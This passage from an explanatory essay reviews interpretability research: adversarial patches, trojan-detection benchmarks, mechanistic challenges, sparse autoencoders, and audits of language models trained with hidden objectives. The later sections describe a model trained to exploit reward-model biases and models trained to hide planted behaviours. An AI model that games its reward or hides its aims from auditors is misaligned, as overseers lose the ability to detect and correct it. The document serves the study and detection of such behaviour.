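Here $A$ produces the patch, applies a random transformation $t$ to it and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $L$ is small when $C$ outputs the target class $y$. The search averages over many photographs, transformations and locations, so the patch has to be "robust", meaning that it works almost anywhere. The term $R$ penalises noisy patterns. It can also include terms that reward realistic patches and penalise any that look like the target class. With these terms, a patch that makes the network output "dog" should not itself look like a dog.

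In one example, the patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained brightly coloured balls. Casper and colleagues hypothesised that the balls caused the mistake, and tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The network's prediction changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. A copy/paste attack like this one pastes one natural image into another to cause a predicted mistake. For most attacks, however, they allowed themselves up to ten natural images to paste, and they displayed the six photographs out of 50 on which the attack worked best, so these examples don't show how often such hypotheses are right.

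Someone still had to look at coloured balls and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). It works as follows:

1. Generate ten synthetic patches for the chosen mistake, using the generator method above.
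2. Run these patches and about a quarter of a million natural images through the target network, and save each one's activations in the layer just before the output.
3. Give each activation $j$ the weight $w_j = \max(0,\, 1 - \sigma_j/\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is its mean over the ten patches and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation. Activations that the patches don't have in common then count for little.
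4. Find the 300 natural images whose activations point in the direction most similar to those of a synthetic patch. Leave out any image for which the network already has the target class among its ten likeliest answers.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random places, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class the most.

A person then looks at the ten images and says what they have in common. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to find working natural patches for all nine copy/paste attacks they knew of on ImageNet classifiers. They also ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse, and for 963 of them the best patch had a success rate of at least 50%. For instance, the network classifies an envelope as a carton when a picture of a cat is pasted onto it. SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. When they tried to make the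 network classify clothing as vehicles and traffic signs, only one patch in 1,000 reached the same success rate.

### What the participants recognised

The 2023 benchmark tested seven existing synthesis methods: robust feature-level adversaries, ordinary adversarial patches, a trojan detector called TABOR, and four versions of feature visualization. Two of these versions visualized the output neuron for the target class, and the other two visualized inner neurons that strongly affect it. Casper and colleagues added SNAFUE and a variant of their own robust feature-level adversaries, in which they retrained the generator to produce a range of patches instead of one at a time.

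For each trojan, the researchers made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together. In the fork question, participants saw ten images meant to make the network answer "cicada" and chose which of eight words the images resembled. The correct choice was "fork", and the seven wrong options were objects with a similar colour or meaning. Nobody could take more than one survey, and an extra question with an obvious answer caught people who weren't paying attention.

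Random guessing among eight options is right 12.5% of the time. Each score for one method on one trojan comes from about 100 people, so its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, where $p$ is the true share of correct answers. The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 5 percentage points. A ten-point gap between two methods on a single trojan could therefore be due to chance.

No single method led people to the right trigger even half of the time. The generator-based adversaries, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualization aimed at the output neuron did best on average. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualization that encoded the image differently showed no convincing success. Visualizing inner neurons helped less than visualizing the output neuron, probably because a network recognizes an object such as a fork through many neurons, most of which also respond to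 other things. No method worked for the style trojans.

Participants who saw all nine sets of images scored highest, at 49%, although their lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues concluded that engineers should want a set of tools rather than one perfect tool. That seems sensible, because each method favours certain kinds of picture and nobody could predict which one would work for a given trojan.

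The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well images and texts match. People performed better and more consistently than CLIP. The comparison is rough because people were scored on their share of correct answers and CLIP on its average confidence in the correct answer. A newer model might do much better.

### How far to trust the scores

The survey format can make a method look better than it is. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that for some style trojans the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones. Respondents who had to choose an option could then pick the right one without recognizing the trojan. With only 12 trojans, a few such coincidences could change the ranking.

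The benchmark also gave each method information that an engineer would lack, namely the wrong class the trojan was meant to produce and, where it mattered, the class of photograph to start from. Someone who only suspects a bug would have to try up to 1,000 target classes and then decide which of the resulting images look suspicious.

The survey also didn't compare the tools with a simpler method, such as looking through the network's mistakes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs. If forks are as common there as among the relabelled training images, about 33 of the photographs show a fork, and the network mistakes about ten of those for cicadas. An engineer who looked through everything wrongly labelled "cicada" might well notice the forks. This method would fail for the patch and style trojans, which never occur in ordinary photographs, but it could work about as well as the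 tools on the most realistic type of trojan.

Casper and Hadfield-Menell helped to invent several of the methods that did best, which could have biased the comparison, though they published all the images and code, and the people who answered the questions had no stake in the result. The choice of triggers could also have introduced bias, more subtly, because most of the triggers are familiar objects and generators trained on photographs of objects are good at drawing them. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced a later contest, acknowledges this and predicts that methods with strong assumptions about what images look like will do well. Casper told Filan that he had used recognisable triggers mainly for convenience and that this made the test somewhat less realistic.

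### The 2024 competition

That contest gave outsiders a chance to beat the 49%. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Each entrant submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers showed them to 100 new participants in the same kind of survey. The network also contained four secret trojans with natural triggers, which entrants could try to identify by any means. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results:

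| Entry | Method | Place in the main contest | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun et al. | RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the 2023 generator method | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| Moore et al. | FEUD, a synthesised patch that a diffusion model refines | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | TextCAVs, a ranked list of words | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Prototype Generation, feature synthesis with weak assumptions | 4 | 3 of 4 |
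| Nguyen | SNAFUE | not entered | 1 of 4 |

The ranking supports Filan's worry about dogs. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top two entries both penalised patches that looked like the target class. Tagade and Rumbelow, who came fourth, found that the ordinary features of the class tended to hide the trojan. The same thing seems to have happened to Nguyen with SNAFUE. Nguyen guessed that a barrel triggered the answer "drum", when the real trigger was a carrot, and that boxing gloves triggered "punching bag", when it was a potted plant.

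*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans, gives detailed scores for the runner-up, FEUD. From FEUD's images, 85% of participants correctly identified the fork trojan, and one of its automatic captions mentioned a fork on a plate. The average was about 59% for patch trojans and 63% for natural ones, but only 12.5% for style trojans, the same as guessing. Only 3% of participants identified the apple trojan, fewer than would have done so by guessing. The average over all 12 trojans was 45%, which would not have beaten the old record.

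In 2023 Casper and colleagues cautioned that trojans may be easier to find than real bugs, because networks learn them unusually strongly. Strength can't be the only factor, since the style trojans nearly always work yet remained hidden, while the fork trojan works less than a third of the time. Reese and colleagues tested the effect of strength directly, on automatic detectors for trojaned language models. They scored the detectors on a scale where 1 means perfectly separating trojaned models from clean ones and 0.5 means guessing. In one set of tests, four detectors scored 1 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with weaker triggers the worst of them fell to roughly 0.5. In another set, on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. A good result on strong trojans therefore may not carry over to weaker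 ones.

Yun's team and Nicolson, the only entrants to find all four secret triggers, also both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This is a fair tactic in a contest, and it could work for an engineer who suspects that someone has tampered with a public model. It doesn't help if the bug comes from the original training data and no clean version exists.

In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) later tried the method on a bug of that kind. The user types a phrase, CLIP turns it into a vector, and a learned linear map turns that into a concept vector inside the target network, so nobody has to collect pictures of the concept. The researchers trained a classifier on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no tube, pacemaker or other support device, so the network could identify collapsed lungs by detecting tubes. It scored 0.81 for this condition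 on test images with the same bias, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 on normal test images.

They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each one pushed the network toward "collapsed lung". Of the top 50, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The difference is large, but Nicolson and colleagues knew what they were looking for and labelled the sentences themselves. They could not determine whether the 13 sentences for the full-data classifier reflected a real bias in the hospital's data, an imperfect translation from CLIP to the target network, or noise in the gradients.

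## Circuits and language models held to the same standard

The trojan benchmark did not include the hardest engineering task on Casper's list, replacing a network with a simpler program reverse-engineered from it. In February 2023, in the seventh part of his sequence, Casper set a small version of that task. He wrote two secret rules for labelling data, trained a network on each, and challenged mechanistic researchers to recover the rules from the networks. Circuit researchers had usually chosen their own problems, and he wanted to see how they would do on someone else's.

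### Two networks with secret labels

The first network sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, into two classes. Casper said that his rule could be stated in one sentence and gave an image of a "1" as a hint. The network's output matched the rule on 95.58% of test images.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this challenge first and the other soon after, spending about 24 working hours on each and a few more days on tests. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), they explain that they started from the layer of 200 neurons just before the output. When they plotted its activations in two dimensions, the images fell along the two arms of a V, with class 0 at the corner. They then synthesised an image for each neuron. One group of 48 neurons responded to the "1" in the hint, another 31 responded to its negative (black and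 white swapped), and the other 121 did nothing useful. If either group fires strongly enough, the network outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0.

To turn this into a rule, they scored each image $x$ by its similarity to the hint image $c$, computed as $\sum_i x_i(c_i - \tfrac12)$ over the pixels. A middling score means class 0. Casper's rule used a different quantity, the distance $\sum_i |x_i - c_i|$, and gave label 1 to images that were either very close to the hint or very far from it. The two rules are nearly the same. If every pixel of $c$ is pure black (0) or pure white (1), then

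$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

so one quantity is just a rescaled version of the other. The recovered rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, which is about as well as one could hope for, since the network itself breaks Casper's rule on more than 4% of test images.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested the mechanism. They first set neurons to zero, but this gave misleading results because the neurons that detect the negative normally make a negative contribution, so setting them to zero partly activated them. Setting neurons to their lowest observed value worked better. Without the "1" detectors, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the "1", and almost as well as before on the others. They then used causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that should be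 equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. In their test, 93–94% of the labels stayed the same.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he regretted the hint, because one person had used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without mechanistic analysis, rather like Bob in Casper's parable. The solution shows that mechanistic analysis can work on a problem its users did not choose, but not that it was the easiest way to find the rule.

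The second network is a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's labelling rule was a short, deliberately inelegant program. It adds and subtracts points according to comparisons such as whether $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$, adds the remainder when a rounded power of $x$ is divided by 8, and labels the pair by the sign of the total. The network trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and labelled 98.6% of the full set correctly.

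Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this program inside. When they fixed the attention mechanism at its average setting, the network still got 92.7% of the pairs right. What remained was close to this rule for inputs $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{answer } 1 \text{ if } \; a_1(A) + b_1(B) > t_1 \;\text{ and }\; a_2(A) + b_2(B) > t_2$$

Each of $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$ is a list with one learned number for every possible input, and the network's later neurons compute the "and". Under causal scrubbing based on this account, the full network labelled 94.1% of inputs correctly. The network had memorised the shapes of the two regions in compressed form and filled in missing points from their neighbours. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's program from the network, because it had never learned that program.

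Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He took the result as a warning to people who expect to find neat programs inside neural networks, and to those who hope to learn about the world by studying what a model has learned. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see it as a loss, since they had explained what the network does and knowing the original program would hardly improve their predictions of its behavior. They seem right if the goal is to debug the network. Casper also predicted very limited progress on thorough explanations of larger models. Two tiny networks can't support much of a conclusion about larger ones, especially since one contained a simple rule and the other did not. Nobody explained how the second network had learned the irregular stripes that the remainder term produces.

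### Ten forecasts for one paper

By 2024 much of the field's effort had moved to sparse autoencoders, the second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a long list. Anthropic had tried them on a one-layer language model. In May 2024 it published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that it was selling to customers. Its researchers could also use the features to change the model's behaviour. If feature $i$ currently has the value $f_i$ and $d_i$ is the direction that the SAE has learned for it, setting the feature to a new value $v$ changes the layer's activations from $x$ to

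$$x' = x + (v - f_i)\,d_i$$

Turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge produced a version of Claude that brought the bridge into almost everything.

Casper had published ten forecasts about the paper on 5 May, before it came out. The Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them with his probabilities. The last column gives his own verdict on the paper.

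| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
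| Show that a model running through its SAE does poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input | 20% | No |
| Detect anomalies from how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | No |
| Do latent adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new bug that was absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits that were not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper scored the paper against his expectations. An event with probability $p$ earned $1-p$ points if it happened and $-p$ if it didn't. Every event therefore costs $p$, and those that happen earn an extra point, so the total is

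$$\text{score} = (\text{number achieved}) - \sum_i p_i = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper's forecasts were all on the right side of 50%, but the paper still fell slightly short of his expectations. The probabilities he gave to the seven events that did not happen sum to exactly 1, so he expected one of them on average and got none. If the seven were independent, there was about a one in three chance by his numbers that none would happen, but they probably weren't independent, since a team that runs one competitive test is more likely to run another. The score alone is weak evidence about SAEs. It matters more that all three successes were things earlier papers had already done.

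The market let people bet on whether at least eight of the ten would happen by 26 May 2025 for a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no", although its creator only presumed this answer and left a short time for objections.

### The charge of safety washing

In *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, Casper praised the paper's experiments but suspected that Anthropic was using interpretability to look safe, writing that its approach "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". He objected to sweeping claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the lack of discussion of interpretability illusions like the one found in BERT. He also disliked the publicity, which included a *New York Times* article on the same day. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already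 asserted in a policy memo that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem, and Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to that claim.

Several commenters thought this unfair. One pointed out that the investors had made the false claim themselves, and that Chris Olah, who led the interpretability work, had told the newspaper that many challenges remained. Casper called the point basically fair but still asked where the misconception had come from. Another said that nobody outside a large company could have tested whether the method scales, so Anthropic was right to do that first and leave other tests for later. A third defended the hype itself, arguing that inviting criticism is a good way to learn your weaknesses.

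The most substantive exchange was about whether changing Claude's behaviour through SAE features already counted as a practical task. Casper thought it didn't, because the researchers had found features first and then shown edits that suited those features. He wanted them to start from a list of edits fixed in advance. They also hadn't compared SAEs with the many other ways to change a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be awkward, because training an SAE takes a lot of computing but each later edit takes little. None of this can settle the charge of safety washing, which concerns the company's motives, but the missing baselines were a real gap either way.

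### Five tiers of rigour

Later in 2024, in the fourteenth part of his sequence, Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers:

1. *Pontification*: researchers look at results and assert an interpretation.
2. *Basic science*: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it holds.
3. *Streetlight or toy demonstrations*: they do a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or one that suits the method.
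4. *Useful engineering*: they show that the tool does a useful task better than other techniques, or does something that other techniques can't.
5. *Net safety benefit*: they show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps make AI more capable.

Casper put the Golden Gate demonstration in the third tier, along with a 2024 method from Samuel Marks and colleagues that he liked much more. Their classifier relied on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies. They looked through SAE features and switched off those that seemed to concern gender, which reduced the bias without needing any data in which gender didn't predict profession. He thought this resembled real debugging, where the engineer may not know in advance what is wrong.

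Casper thought that one study, from 2023, had barely reached the fourth tier. In that study, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught some of them to very strong players. Christopher Potts suggested another candidate, a fine-tuning method inspired by interpretability findings, but Casper judged the connection too loose. He placed nothing in the fifth tier.

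The last tier reflects a change in what worried Casper. After years of complaining that mechanistic tools were useless, he wondered whether he should have thought more about what would happen if they worked. He expected them to favour defenders, since removing an ability from a model this way is probably easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that AI companies would use them only for safety, and thought outsiders would struggle to check whether they did. The chess study is impressive and useful but has no obvious bearing on risk, which shows how work can meet some tiers without meeting others.

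Casper also made eight new forecasts about the next major SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, this time counting only results that beat other methods in a fair comparison. Someone at DeepMind replied that "the next paper" was a fragile test, since a team with one good result would publish it immediately rather than wait for more. Casper answered that his probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected only 1.65 successes, and promised not to complain much if a paper did one thing really well. A forecasting site gave a 63% chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper said he would bet on a higher figure.

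### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that, in its own test, detectors built on SAE features did worse than a linear probe at recognising harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the layer's activations with a threshold. The SAE-based detectors could do well on familiar requests, but they generalised worse than the probe to kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The probe also needed far less compute.

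This could happen because an SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They also lose some information because the reconstruction is imperfect. Researchers hoped that features matching human concepts would more than make up for this loss by generalising better to new cases, but on this task they did not.

Nanda later concluded from the team's experience that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses about something unexpected in a model. For detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind, they did worse than linear probes and steering vectors, which are concept vectors added to a model's activations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, an online guide to practical interpretability, cites similar evidence on known concepts from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which simple baselines outperformed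 SAEs at steering language models and plain prompting did best.

Nanda's distinction may leave out a case in which developers know exactly which concept they are looking for but have no labels to train a probe. For example, a model might tell people what they want to hear, and its developers can't collect examples where this differs from what the model believes because they don't know the right answers themselves. The biography classifier was a small version of this problem. One commenter on DeepMind's results argued that interpretability has its best chance of an advantage in such cases, but also thought that some of the bad news should lower people's confidence in interpretability as a whole and not only in SAEs.

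### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

SAEs did better at a task that required hypotheses. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked teams who knew nothing about it to find out what was wrong. The aim involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of safety papers, the researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just a list of habits.

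Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Two of them had SAEs and quickly came across features related to bias in reward models. The third had no SAEs but could search the training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model. Access to something beyond the model's answers seems to have helped, but the game can't show that SAEs were more useful than searching the data, because the teams with SAEs had the data too. Each team made only one attempt, so differences in skill or luck could also have mattered a good deal.

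Casper responded with the fifteenth part of his sequence, whose title calls the audit "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". In a comment below it, he guessed that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge in this case, and said that in real life developers could and would fix such a model with more adversarial fine-tuning. On this account, the SAE is a diagnostic tool, and developers use an ordinary method to repair the model.

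Anthropic researchers have since returned to the same model with a tool that translates activations into plain English. AI agents with this tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with baseline tools, and they could do so without the training data. This is better evidence for examining a model's internals than the original game, because using the training data was the easiest other way to find the answer. The evidence still comes from only one model with one planted problem.

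### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Anthropic's *AuditBench* extends the exercise to 56 language models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent acts as the auditor, using one of 13 sets of tools to investigate a model and identify its hidden behaviour. Using an agent allows many more trials than a contest between human teams. The benchmark also compares methods that examine the model's internals with methods that don't.

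The most effective tools overall used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model, and the agent read the answers. These tools did not examine the model's internals. Interpretability tools could help, but mainly on the easier targets, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents about it, much like the first stage of training in the 2025 audit. When a model had learned from example conversations instead, or had been trained more strongly against revealing its secret, tools that helped on the easy models often made the agent do worse.

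Even an accurate tool can do harm if the agent uses it badly. Anthropic found that tools that surfaced good evidence on their own often failed to improve the whole investigation. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the signal from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Casper's image benchmark avoided part of this problem by giving people eight possible triggers to choose from, whereas an auditor has to come up with the hypothesis. The result therefore depends partly on the agent, and a better one might get more out of the same SAE. The result also casts doubt on the 2025 success as a guide to harder cases, because the model involved was trained partly with the method that made the AuditBench models easy to audit.

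### Interpretability in a system card

AI companies also use these tools on models without deliberately planted problems. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, included an examination of its internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on these methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers used gradients to find which features had mattered for a given behaviour. Some of the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", and one was labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

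If a feature like "avoiding suspicion" is active while the model writes innocent-looking code, a developer has a good reason to look more closely. But the label is a hypothesis, like the claim that a neuron detects dogs. A list of active features also can't show whether someone who only read the transcripts would have spotted the same problem. And because nobody planted these behaviours, there is no complete list of them to check how many the SAE missed.

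The earlier case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence that internal access can help, because behavioural tests alone had missed the problem.
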